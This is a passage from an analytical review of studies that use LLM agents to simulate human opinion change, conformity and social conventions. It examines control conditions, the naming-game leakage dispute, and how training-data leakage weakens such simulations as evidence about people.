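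In another control, the agents answered the survey again without speaking. This changed 16% of answers on GPT-6-sol, and between 5% and 30% across the models, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. Random variation is therefore unlikely to have produced the large majorities. Something about composing an argument changed the agents' answers, even when no other agent was there to respond.

The starting composition of a room often mattered little too. GPT-6-sol had enough personas on both sides of seven questions, and on six of them, rooms ended close together whether they began unanimously for one position, unanimously for the other or evenly divided. Some rooms reached a majority for a position that no member had held at the start, which is hard to explain by members adopting one another's opinions. Rooms ended on the side that most personas had favoured in the survey, and on five of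 the seven questions the Korean public's actual view lay outside the range of end points. The starting composition mattered more on climate technology for GPT-6-luna, whose initially unanimous rooms ended with 6 or 2.3 agents on the first position, depending on which position they began with.

The agents may still have influenced one another despite these results. All six run on the same model, so an agent's peers may be giving it the arguments it would have produced alone, and the room could then reach the same result even if the peers had some influence. Jang and colleagues found a trace of such influence when they compared individual rooms. For GPT-6-sol, the final count differed between debate and monologue by 0.32 agents more than it did between two runs of the monologue. Most of this excess came from the one question on which the personas were fairly divided at the start, whether to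 solve environmental problems by stricter penalties or voluntary effort.

A before-and-after comparison without a no-discussion control therefore gives little evidence of influence, even if the conversation is convincing. Reading the transcripts would not help much, because the judges scored rooms in which no agent changed sides at least as high for reasoning, respect and responsiveness as rooms in which 47% of agents did.

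### A position stated once

So far, the agents had debated without being told how they had answered the survey. Jang and colleagues repeated the debate with a line added to each agent's first speaking prompt, stating which side the agent supported.

On GPT-6-sol, the share of agents changing sides fell from 48% to zero. Across the six models, it fell from 40–49% to 0–15%. When the researchers assigned positions instead of using the agents' own answers, the share fell from 48–50% to 1–27%. Having each agent argue for its side in an opening statement had a similar effect. With the same models and personas, a single line that most theories of deliberation don't cover can determine whether half the simulated people change sides or none do.

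The line appeared only in the first round, so something must have carried its effect into the later rounds. In a smaller experiment on GPT-6-sol, agents argued for an assigned side in an opening statement, and none of them left that side. Removing an ally's statements from the transcript shown with the survey made no difference, but removing the agent's own statements brought movement back to 47%. The agents seem to have kept their positions largely because the survey prompt contained their own arguments for them.

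That would also explain the movement in the sealed monologue. An agent that doesn't know its earlier answer may argue for whichever side the model finds easier to defend, then read its own argument and agree with it. This reading is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Jang and colleagues point out that the agent might be keeping its answers consistent, persuading itself by repeating reasons, or treating the stated position as an instruction, and they did not separate these possibilities.

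### The Shin-Kori reactors

The policy debates have no human counterpart, so they cannot show how much people would have changed their views. Jang and colleagues therefore turned to a real deliberation from 2017, in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, should resume or halt. Organisers surveyed the panel before it received information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion session.

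Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real answers to the first survey, choosing records that matched the panel in initial opinion, sex and age. Each persona gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

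| | Before information | After information | After debate | After monologue | After debate, real first answer restated | After debate, fictional plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47 | 41 | 44 | 46 | 51 | 37 |
| GPT-6-luna | 70 | 63 | 45 | 48 | 53 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43 | 39 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 28 | 43 | 31 |
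| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51 | 35 | 37 | 46 | 52 | 20 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89 | 61 | 43 | 49 | 53 | 43 |

The panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. During the discussion, the panel's support for resuming moved from 59.3% to 59.2%, while support in the GPT-6-luna and Qwen simulations fell by about 18 points each. The monologues ended within 9 points of the debates, and neither format reproduced the panel's final figure with any model.

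Real people changed their views too. The undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% in the first survey to 3.3% by the end, and the people who formed an opinion split between the two sides in a way that left the balance between them almost unchanged. Others may have switched in opposite directions, but the organisers released only totals for the later surveys, so individual changes are not visible. When agents could reserve judgement, between 11% and 67% did so at the start, and between 0% and 27% after the debate. The clearest failure is in where the agents' opinions ended up, and the evidence that individual agents switched too often is weaker.

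In the real session, panel members heard experts, asked questions and had moderators, whereas the agents only read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. A fuller simulation might do better, though most models had already failed to match the panel's opinion before the agents read the summaries.

When Jang and colleagues told the agents how their real counterparts had answered the first survey, the final figures came closer to the panel's. Between 30% and 49% of these agents had disagreed with their counterparts after reading the summaries, and 88–100% of those ended up on their counterparts' side. The better match comes from human answers copied into the prompt, and an analyst could have obtained much of it by looking at the first survey.

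#### Who made the argument

Jang and colleagues tested what changes an agent's position by showing each agent the same argument against its current position under four labels. The labels attributed the argument to another participant, an expert, the agent's own previous turn, or no stated source.

On GPT-6-sol, 18% of agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as another participant's, 34% when it was labelled as an expert's, 75% when it had no label and 93% when it was labelled as the agent's own. In every model, agents switched most often when the argument was labelled as their own (81–93%), and less often when it was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label. Claude-Haiku-5.5 was the only model on which agents switched less often for an expert's argument than for another participant's.

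The finding complicates the idea that agents are simply too eager to please those around them, because these agents discounted their peers. The smallest figure, 10% for DeepSeek, may reflect hardly any persuasion, since 5–30% of answers change when the models are asked the same question again. But people did not take this test, and they too might give less weight to a stranger in the group than to an expert. The effect of the "own turn" label looks least human, because nearly all the agents accepted an argument against their position when it was labeled as something they had just said.

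#### A plant that does not exist

When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. This prior knowledge could have distorted the comparison, so Jang and colleagues reran the experiment with a fictional plant called Garam and changed the nearby place names. In the rerun, no model's final figure came more than 2 points closer to the panel's, and three moved further away.

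Jang and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the outcome does not explain the mismatch. This seems right, since such knowledge should have favoured resuming and the agents ended up against it. But the test doesn't rule out some effect of that knowledge. With the fictional name, five of the six models were less favourable to resuming even before reading the summaries, and GPT-6-luna's support fell from 70% to 43%. The real name may have moved these models towards the known result, which would make the original simulation look better than it was. It may also have carried other associations. The fictional version kept the real earthquake, fault line and cost figures, so a model might still have recognised the case.

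### Conformity compared with people

Other studies put humans and agents through the same exchange. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, 341 people rated how strongly they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, from 0 to 4. They then saw the opinions of their neighbours in a network, rated the statement again and chose whom to follow. Each of twelve open-weight models stood in for every person, prompted with a persona based on demographics and personality and with the same neighbours' opinions.

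The researchers measured social influence as the correlation between two differences:

- the neighbours' average rating minus the person's own first rating
- the person's second rating minus the first

The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55. Eight of those 11 differences were statistically significant. The models also changed their ratings more than people did on average, and their changes were only weakly related to those of the individuals they represented.

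This is evidence of excess change, but the correlation is a weak test of conformity in particular. The first rating is subtracted in both differences, so they tend to rise and fall together even if the neighbours have no effect. Suppose an agent ignores its n neighbours and picks its second rating at random, and that all the ratings are independent and equally spread out. The expected correlation is then

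1 / √(2(1 + 1/n))

This is 0.5 with one neighbour and approaches 0.71 with many. An agent that ignored its neighbours could therefore appear more conformist than people. The models were probably not that random, because the prompt included each agent's first rating and the reason for it. But they ran at a high temperature, and the experiment had no control without neighbours to show how much their ratings would have changed anyway.

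In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared groups instead of individuals. They recruited 2,832 people in the United States, put them in groups of four and gave each group one of 107 topics. Each person privately reported an opinion, had a short online conversation with each of the other three members, then privately reported an opinion again. Language models then simulated each participant. Each agent's memory contained the person's demographics, initial opinion, reasons for that opinion and first post.

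Their measure of convergence is the change in the spread of opinion within a group:

change in spread = standard deviation at the end − standard deviation at the start

A negative value means that members moved closer together. The average for human groups was near zero in both public posts and private opinions, while groups of agents converged strongly in both. As with Shin-Kori, individuals may still have changed, since some members could have moved apart while others came together.

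The group results come from seven topics with a scientific consensus, such as whether the position of the planets at birth influences personality. Drift should be strongest on such topics. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, which also tested prompts asking for confirmation bias, found that agents converged on the scientifically accepted answer. The convergence in DEBATE could therefore be due to conformity or a shared default, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

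Chuang and colleagues reduced the problem by training Llama-3.1-8B further on the participants' messages. Its groups then converged much less, even on topics left out of the training, though some excess convergence remained. The training only taught the model to write the next message as a person would, so making individual messages more human-like seems to have made the group behave more like a human group.

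Pohl and colleagues' results also suggest that simulated people can change their opinions by the right amount without responding to arguments as real people do. When the models started from people's actual opinions, five of the six showed no significant bias in either direction. But the models' rankings of which Reddit comments were convincing barely correlated with those of the people they simulated (average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02). The models tended to prefer the same comments whatever persona they had, while people disagreed about which comments were good.

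### How agents can be both too fixed and too changeable

Excess rigidity and excess change are compatible because they arise under different conditions, and sometimes because researchers measure different things.

What the prompt repeats can greatly affect how much agents change their opinions. In the Korean debates, one line turned very changeable agents into immovable ones. The personas that Larooij and Törnberg's platform repeats at every step may have the same effect, though nobody has tested the platform with this control. But restating an opinion does not always keep agents from changing it. The prompts in the belief-network experiment included the agent's own rating and reason, and the agents in DEBATE kept their initial opinions in memory, yet both groups changed their opinions more than people did.

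The difference may come partly from what the agents had already said. The Korean agents defended a side and then answered a survey with that defence in front of them. Those in the belief-network experiment had written only a short private reason. The next prompt described this as their current belief, listed their neighbours' views and asked them to explain their "update", which may have encouraged them to change their views. Pohl and colleagues similarly suspect that models trained to follow instructions tend to act on any option a prompt mentions, but they did not test this. No experiment described here varied these features one at a time, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

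Whether simulated people appear to change too easily also depends on how change is measured. A two-option survey question records a change only when an agent switches sides, while a five-point scale also records a move from "strongly agree" to "agree". Agents that make many small moves can therefore switch sides too rarely between two survey waves and still change too much on a finer scale.

Agents' self-reports can also differ from their behavior. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in an 18-turn conversation with a neutral partner. After turns 6, 12 and 18, each agent completed a questionnaire about its symptoms, scored from 0 to 36, and three language models rated the symptoms visible in what it had written.

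For personas with strong symptoms, the average self-report hardly changed, from 28.2 to 28.4, while the observers' rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. For moderate symptoms, the self-report stayed at 16.8 and the observers' rating fell from 13.2 to 10.8. The drop in the observers' rating for strong symptoms ranged from 1.6 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 on GPT-5.1. The steady self-reports aren't surprising, since the model still has the persona's description when it fills in the questionnaire. If opinions behave the same way, a researcher who surveys the agents will find them rigid even as their posts become more alike.

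The fading may not be a change in the persona. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversation may have run out of relevant topics, that a neutral partner gives little encouragement to show symptoms, and that the raters may judge longer texts differently. The raters also agreed less with one another as the conversations went on. No humans took part in the same conversations, so it is unknown how much their visible symptoms would have faded.

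Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, found a similar gap with opinions. They asked agents for their views on topics from taxes to Coca-Cola, then paired them for conversations. Agents with opposite stated preferences rarely ended in open disagreement, and most of their conversations ended in a neutral position. This was true even when prompts had told the agents which side to take.

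The length and form of a simulation can determine whether its agents change too little or too easily. An unchanged survey prompt keeps an agent's answers around the same point, but in a conversation every turn adds text that can affect the next answer. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which agents start from real human opinions but gradually leave the range where their responses resemble people's. Their experiment covered only one step, so it provides evidence of the risk but doesn't measure how drift grows over time. They also found that all six models failed when they had to generate the starting opinions as well as the changes.

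DEBATE offers some evidence of such accumulation. When GPT-5-mini predicted a participant's next message from the real conversation so far, the opinion in its message was off by an average of 1.04 points on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. When the agents generated the whole conversation, the error rose to 1.28, and it also rose for every other model tested. These conversations lasted three rounds, and we don't yet know how such errors would develop over the 10,000 steps of a simulation like Larooij and Törnberg's.

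## Training-data leakage: when the agents already know the theory

Even if LLM agents held and changed their opinions exactly as people do, they could still be poor evidence for a theory, because the model may have been trained on text that describes it. Leakage occurs when a model's training data contains the theory, experiment or result that the simulation is meant to test. In ordinary data analysis, leakage usually means that the training data included the test questions, and researchers can often get round this by writing new ones. Leakage is harder to prevent in a simulation of society, because the simulation may be testing an idea that thousands of textbooks explain.

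### What a model may have learned

A model may have learned a study's exact results, so that its agents can match the human figures without resembling humans in any other way. Or it may have learned only the general theory. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of LLM agents in a laboratory asset market, also asked the models about the original human experiment. Several of them named the paper and its authors and described its main finding, that prices can stay far from what an asset is worth. None gave the right figure for how high the price bubble had gone. Their answers were mostly around 100 to 300, and the true figure was close to 1,000. This gap in what the models had learned would protect a comparison of exact prices but not a test of whether bubbles form at all, and many social theories predict only the direction of an effect.

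A model may also have learned how people conventionally behave in a famous game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if they keep cooperating. People often defect in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the best move. One model, Qwen3-32B, always cooperated in the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were copying how people usually play the original game.

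Knowledge of later events matters when researchers set a simulation in the past, as with the Shin-Kori panel, whose recommendation the models already knew.

### Leakage and leading prompts

A researcher can also give the hypothesis away in the prompt, which would spoil a simulation even if the model had never read any social science. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 LLM simulation studies, describes a fake news simulation in which the researchers' original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and instructed them to do the same. When the auditors deleted this instruction, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%.

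Rewriting the prompt fixes that fault, but it doesn't remove leakage if the model can still recognise the situation. The audit also covered a simulation of Fritz Heider's balance theory, under which people tend to befriend the enemies of their enemies. The agents received a list of who liked and disliked whom, and they often cited Heider's theory by name in their reasoning.

The audit measured the two faults separately. Six recent models correctly guessed the aim of a study from its instructions in 65.2% of cases, and they judged that 50.6% of instructions steered the agents more than necessary. Steering also makes a study's aim easier to guess, so it partly accounts for the 65.2%. The 50.6% may be too high, because the models agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to flag ordinary descriptions of an agent's personality as excessive steering.

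### The naming game

The most detailed dispute about leakage concerns an experiment on conventions. A convention is an arbitrary choice that people make because others in their group make it, such as greeting with a handshake or a bow. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances*, asked whether LLM agents could settle on one without anybody coordinating them. They used the naming game, which works as follows:

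1. The program picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent sees a list of ten letters, in random order, and picks one without knowing its partner's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's next prompt lists its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points.

The prompt describes a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and each agent answers which letter Player 1 should pick. The agents are not told that they belong to a population.

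With all four models that Flint Ashery and colleagues tested, the whole population came to use a single letter. Groups of 200 agents and groups that chose from 26 letters also converged. Human groups had done the same in an earlier laboratory experiment by Baronchelli and Damon Centola.

The second finding, called collective bias, was that some letters won much more often than others, even where individual agents had no initial preference. The clearest evidence comes from a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents on Llama-3.1-70B began by picking M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. In their second interaction, they nearly always repeated a letter that had matched (99.4%) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%), and neither letter was ahead yet. By the third interaction, they picked M 56.3% of the time.

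This happened because the agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases, but an agent with the same history and the letters swapped chose Q in only 45%. Small asymmetries of this kind grow, because agents who favour M make M more successful for everyone they meet.

For the third finding, Flint Ashery and colleagues took populations that had already settled on a letter and added committed agents that always played the other one. Once there were enough committed agents, the rest switched. In a human experiment of this design, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. In the LLM populations, it ranged from 2%, about one agent in 48, to 67%, a majority, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with.

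### The objection about memory

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises two objections to the first of these findings. The simpler one is about memory. In the classic naming game, where agents follow written rules instead of using language models, each agent keeps a list of words. After a match, both agents delete every word except the matched one, so they must use it next time. Barrie and Törnberg point to a line in the simulation code and argue that this rule makes later agreement on the word trivial.

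Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the rule is a standard part of the game and governs only what happens within a pair. In their view, the result to explain is how pairs that have agreed on different words come to agree with one another. They add that the rule treats all words alike, so it cannot explain why some words win more often.

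The objection probably does not apply to the LLM agents. The original article describes deletion only for the classic model, which it uses as a comparison. Its LLM agents see their recent interactions, including the failures, and can still pick any letter. The reply does not mention this.

### The argument from leakage, and the reply

The more important objection is that the agents may have known what to do. As an argument, it has four premises:

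1. The models' training data contain the research on coordination games.
2. A model can recognise such a game from the prompt.
3. It knows the best move after a match and knows that play will end in a convention.
4. Agents who acted on this knowledge would converge, and so would agents who worked out a convention by interacting.

If all four are true, the two explanations are observationally equivalent: they predict the same result, and convergence cannot decide between them.

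Nobody disputes the first premise. For the second and third, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled any existing model or theory in social science, what the optimal move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". GPT-4.1 scored the answers and the researchers checked its scoring. Most models recognised a coordination game, though GPT-4.1, in the answer that Barrie and Törnberg print, did not call it the naming game. Most also knew that a player should repeat a successful choice. They did less well at predicting the outcome, although many managed it. (The question made this easier by assuming that the game would converge.)

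Barrie and Törnberg think disguising the game would probably not help, because a model can recognise its structure under other names. In the original study, Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random strings and also tried two rewritten prompts, and their populations still reached a biased consensus.

In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that the models recognise a coordination game but dispute how much prior knowledge the models have of it. GPT-4.1's answer described "both" players searching for a common choice and then locking it in, so the model was predicting agreement between two players, not among 24. To check this, the researchers asked eight models, five times each, whether the game was against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. Since most research on the naming game involves populations, they take this as a strong sign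 that the models were not relying on prior knowledge.

That last inference is too strong. The instructions describe a game against Player 2, and the models' answers mainly reflect that wording. A model can misjudge the size of the group and still use what it has learned about coordinating with one partner. The models also answered before play began. Several people in the human experiment guessed partway through that their partner had changed, and it is unknown whether LLM agents make the same inference during play.

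The objection to the fourth premise is stronger. If players always kept their first successful choice, as the models recommended, players from a pair that had agreed on F would never agree with players from a pair that had agreed on J. Keeping a choice that worked is sensible for each player, but it would prevent the group from reaching consensus.

A more flexible strategy can also fail. Suppose agents repeat their letter after a match and copy their partner's letter after a mismatch, which is close to what the Llama agents did in their second interaction. When an M agent meets a Q agent, they swap letters, and when two agents with the same letter meet, neither changes. A population that starts with 14 agents favouring M and 10 favouring Q therefore keeps that split indefinitely.

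Agents must therefore reach consensus in some other way, probably by looking back over several interactions. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), a study of naming games between different models, found that language models tend to play the majority name in their memory. An agent that does this doesn't abandon M after a single encounter with Q. When one letter is slightly ahead, more agents then switch to it than away from it, and its lead grows.

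The reply also cites the experiments with committed minorities, in which the other agents gave way. Agents following a script towards a fixed outcome would have ignored the minority, and agents who knew that one should keep to an established convention would have resisted it. One population of Llama-3.1-70B agents even abandoned its letter for the other with no committed agents present, contrary to the strategy that models recommend when asked.

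### Which findings each explanation covers

Barrie and Törnberg are right about convergence on its own, if leakage means something looser than a memorised script. A model could have learned from its training text that people who want to coordinate should follow their partners' recent choices, and that habit would produce a convention. But a player who had never heard of game theory might adopt the same habit after reading the payoffs, and the final agreement would look the same.

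The same habit would also let a committed minority win, since agents who keep meeting Q would start to play Q. So the minorities' success in overturning conventions rules out a fixed script but not a learned strategy.

Leakage of the theory explains the details much less well. No theory of conventions predicts that M should beat Q, or that the favourite should depend on the model. A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), found that interaction can even reverse a preference. Single Llama agents given the words "straight" and "gay" leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The researchers could calculate such outcomes from a table of how one agent responds to every possible memory. Collective bias therefore comes from the model's own response patterns, which an agent's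 first choice alone does not reveal.

Those habits presumably come from training too, though not from reading about conventions. Bin Tareaf ran a naming game on twelve smaller models and found that a shared preference for particular names produced much of the agreement, even when each agent saw the list in a different order. Such a preference may explain part of the agreement in some populations, but it is less likely to explain the two-letter results, where agents started out close to neutral.

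The tipping points are also evidence against the idea that the agents were recalling a known result. If they were reproducing the human experiment, they should have tipped at around 25%. They tipped anywhere from 2% to 67%, and in Bin Tareaf's experiment none of the seven models with a measurable tipping point fell within the human range of 21–25%. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe their minority results as matching predictions from human experiments, but only the general pattern matches.

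So the findings that are hardest to attribute to leakage also resemble human behavior least. Collective bias and the scattered tipping points suggest that interaction affects what these agents do, but they give little reason to think the same happens among people. Flint Ashery and colleagues were studying populations of AI agents and explicitly declined to treat them as stand-ins for human participants. Leakage matters less for that purpose, since agents that coordinate by drawing on their training data are still coordinating. It becomes a serious problem when somebody cites the experiment as evidence of how human conventions form.

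### What asking a model can prove

Asking a model about a theory shows that it can retrieve the theory. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that whether the model uses the theory when it plays a person is a separate question, which they consider hard to settle.

There is evidence that a model can correctly predict how a change will affect people's behavior without its agents reproducing that effect in a simulation. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models in two ways on 30 experiments based on classic human studies. First the model predicted the direction in which a change, such as a higher penalty, would move the outcome. Then agents run on the same model acted out the situation with and without the change. The best model scored 0.847 for getting the direction right when predicting, but only 0.453 when simulating.

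Zheng and colleagues explain the gap with an example. Suppose that people cooperate only when they believe it pays, and that a reform raises the share who believe this from a quarter to three quarters. Cooperation among people rises by the same amount. A model might represent these beliefs perfectly, but if its agents strongly tend to be helpful, they will cooperate before and after the reform, and the simulation will show no effect.

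Bin Tareaf asked models to name the games they were playing and found that their accuracy did not predict any of their behaviour in the games. A model that passes Barrie and Törnberg's quiz may therefore be playing the naming game without drawing on the literature. A model that cannot name a theory might still have absorbed the theory's predictions from novels, news and ordinary conversation.

An agent's spontaneous references to a theory while it is deciding are better evidence, as when the agents in the balance-theory simulation cited Heider. Even these are not conclusive, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. In early 2024, Flint Ashery and colleagues informally asked several models about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Most answered that they had based their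 choices on the existing literature. The researchers concluded that leakage might make LLMs unsuitable for that game.

### A simulation of Putnam's theory

The naming game at least leaves open which letter will win, but many simulations test a theory that specifies the result in advance. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued that communities solve shared problems more easily when they have social capital, meaning dense social networks, trust, and norms of reciprocity (the expectation that people will help one another). His book *Bowling Alone* made the idea famous well beyond political science.

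*From Blueprint to Reality* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) models this theory in a simulated community. Its agents are based on older respondents to a Chinese national survey, with details such as age, education and income. In each of 25 rounds, some agents propose a joint action, which their contacts accept or refuse. Those who accept then decide privately whether to keep their promise, and the action succeeds if more than half do. Ties between agents, trust and norms then change in response to what happened.

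With 20 agents, the results closely matched Putnam's theory. Network density, the share of possible ties that exist, rose from 0.158 to 0.342. By the end, about 76% of joint actions succeeded. Trust and reciprocity also grew, and ties within close groups strengthened faster than ties between groups. Three language models produced the same general pattern.

Ling and colleagues report a correlation of 0.976 between network density and successful action, but any two quantities that rise steadily over 25 rounds will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other.

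They also compared the agents with 20 real older adults. Both groups read eight descriptions of a community and said whether they would use a new digital care service there. The descriptions varied in whether neighbours knew one another, whether the service came from a trusted source and whether people usually helped each other. Across the eight descriptions, the share of people willing to use the service correlated at 0.974 with the share of agents willing to use it. For both groups, trust mattered most and networks least. This is evidence that the agents respond in the right direction to a hypothetical choice, but the sample is small and the comparison does not test how networks or cooperation develop.

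All three features affected the agents more strongly than they affected people, and the agents' responses varied only one-twentieth as much. Ling and colleagues attribute the stronger effects to "cleaner causal reasoning", undisturbed by emotion or tiredness. Agents that knew Putnam's theory and applied it would show the same pattern. Agents that were merely too uniform, as simulated people often are, might also show it, so the low variation doesn't prove leakage.

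Ling and colleagues report no test for leakage. They did not ask the models whether they recognised the theory, or try a version in which Putnam's predictions would be wrong. The agreement between three models is not evidence against leakage, because all three were very probably trained on text about Putnam. Ling and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they removed parts of the software. Cooperation fell by 72% without the decision-making component, but this shows only that the simulation depends on the component, not where the component's decisions come from.

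The prompts and rules may be a bigger problem than leakage, because they build in the theory. Each agent is given numerical scores for its trust and its belief in reciprocity, and must then say how its trust affects its willingness to take part. After an interaction, it has to describe how its trust has changed, and the prompt includes a sample answer in which trust grows because a neighbour kept his word. Some rules also raise trust after kept promises and lower it after broken ones. A model with no knowledge of Putnam could produce much of the result by following these instructions.

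### What leakage does to the weight of a result

Bayes' theorem also shows how much leakage can reduce a simulation's value as evidence. In an example with invented numbers, a reader starts out 50% confident that denser networks make real communities better at acting together.

Without leakage, the simulation might show the effect with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.20 if it is false. Seeing the effect then raises the reader's confidence to

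0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%

Now suppose that the model has learned the theory and that its agents tend to act it out. They would do this even if Putnam were wrong about real communities, because the books would still describe the theory in the same way. If the probability of seeing the effect when the claim is false rises to 0.90, the result is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The simulation looks the same in both cases, but in the second the reader learns almost nothing from it. It isn't evidence against Putnam either, so the evidence from real communities keeps whatever weight it had before.

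A reader usually won't know which case applies. If both seem equally likely, the probability of seeing the effect when the claim is false is 0.55, the average of 0.20 and 0.90, and confidence in the claim rises to about 63%. A good test for leakage would be valuable because it could move that confidence towards 83% or 51%.

Leakage would also weaken a negative result, though less completely. If the simulation failed to show the effect, confidence would drop to about 6% without leakage (0.05 against 0.80) but only to 33% with it (0.05 against 0.10).

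### People who know the theory

A defender of simulation can object that people learn social theories too. Barrie and Törnberg raise this point themselves, citing the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that the concepts of social science can enter the practices they describe and change them. A town council that has heard of Putnam may fund a community centre to build trust, and residents may join a club because they have read that clubs are good for the neighbourhood.

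Barrie and Törnberg also cite a 1991 study by John Carter and Michael Irons as evidence that economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games. The example is weaker than it sounds because Carter and Irons used an ultimatum game and attributed the students' behaviour mainly to the kind of person who chooses economics, rather than to what the course taught.

Still, the general point is sound. If some residents act on a theory, a faithful simulation should include residents who know it. It should also match the real community in how many know the theory, how well they know it, and whether they act on it. One of the agents in Ling and colleagues' community is a 72-year-old woman in poor health with no formal education. A real woman with her history might never have heard of social capital, but the model that plays her and all her neighbours could probably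 explain the theory in detail.

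## How leakage can be tested, and what each test shows

A theory that a model has learned affects a simulation only if the model uses it to generate an agent's actions, which researchers can't observe directly. They look for traces instead, such as a telltale word in an agent's reasoning or a habit that persists after it no longer benefits the agent. These traces can have other causes, and a model can use the theory without leaving any.

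### Searching the agents' reasoning

The easiest test is to read the reasons agents give for their decisions. If an agent names the experiment or its authors, the model has recognised it. *Machine Spirits* applied this test to its asset market, which copies a 2008 experiment by the economist Cars Hommes and colleagues.

In each market, six agents predict an asset's next price over 50 periods. The asset pays a dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5%, so the asset is worth 3/0.05, or 60. The actual price depends on what the agents expect:

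price now = (average prediction for the next period + 3) / 1.05

If all six expect 60, the price is 60, and if all six expect 200, it is about 193, so optimistic expectations are largely self-fulfilling. In five of the six human markets, the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row, which *Machine Spirits* counts as a bubble.

The agents had to justify every prediction, and the researchers searched these justifications for about thirty words and phrases, including "laboratory", "previous experiments" and the original authors' names. They also showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment the instructions came from and what it had found, repeating each question five times. The table shows the answers alongside what the agents did in markets where all six agents ran on the same model.

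| Model | Keywords in justifications | Named the experiment | Described the finding | Markets with a bubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | yes | yes | all |
| Gemini-3-Flash | yes | yes | yes | none |
| GPT-5 Mini | no | yes | yes | none |
| GPT-4.1 | no | yes | yes | none |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | no | no | yes | none |
| o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B | no | no | no | all |
| Qwen3-32B | no | no | no | 40% |
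| Six other models | no | no | no | none |

The keyword search missed three of the five models that could describe the finding, so the absence of keywords is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned about the study. Keyword matches can also be misleading. For example, o3 used the word "laboratory" in 311 of its 1,800 justifications, but it did so while working out how to earn more, without trying to copy human participants.

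Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price formula, although the agents never received it. No keyword search would have caught this possible sign of leakage. The model may have learned the formula from the paper, or it may have worked it out, since the formula is standard in finance and the instructions explained that higher predictions raise demand.

The last column of the table shows that of the five models that could describe the finding, only o3 produced bubbles, while four of the ten that showed no knowledge of it did. *Machine Spirits* concludes that leakage does not drive the models' core behaviour, and this seems right for the bubbles. However, the more capable models are more likely to know the literature and better able to calculate that the asset is worth 60. They may have learned that calculation from finance textbooks, in which case a market without bubbles could reflect leakage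 of a different theory.

*Machine Spirits* also suggests that Qwen3-14B, whose markets most resembled the human ones, is a better stand-in for people than o3 because it shows no sign of leakage. This preference is reasonable, though Qwen3-14B may still have learned about bubbles from other sources.

### Changing the names

If agents' behaviour depends on memorised accounts of a particular place or game, it should change when the same rules are given a new cover story. Jang and colleagues tested this with a fictional nuclear plant, and Flint Ashery and colleagues tested it by replacing the letters in the naming game with random strings. The main result held in both studies.

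If agents behave the same way after a change of names, this shows only that they did not depend on the names. The model may still recognise the rules, as Barrie and Törnberg argued. A change in behaviour is also hard to interpret, because models can react to wording that carries no information.

SILICA, a benchmark that Bin Tareaf published in August 2026, runs twelve open-weight models in five environments with published human results: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, contributions to a shared pot, bargaining over money, a game of outguessing an opponent, and the naming game. Some versions change the rules, and others change only the presentation. Reversing the order in which the two actions were listed reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama-3.1. Changes of presentation had a detectable effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but a researcher who renamed the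 actions and saw a drop of 58 points might well conclude that the model no longer recalled the game from its training data.

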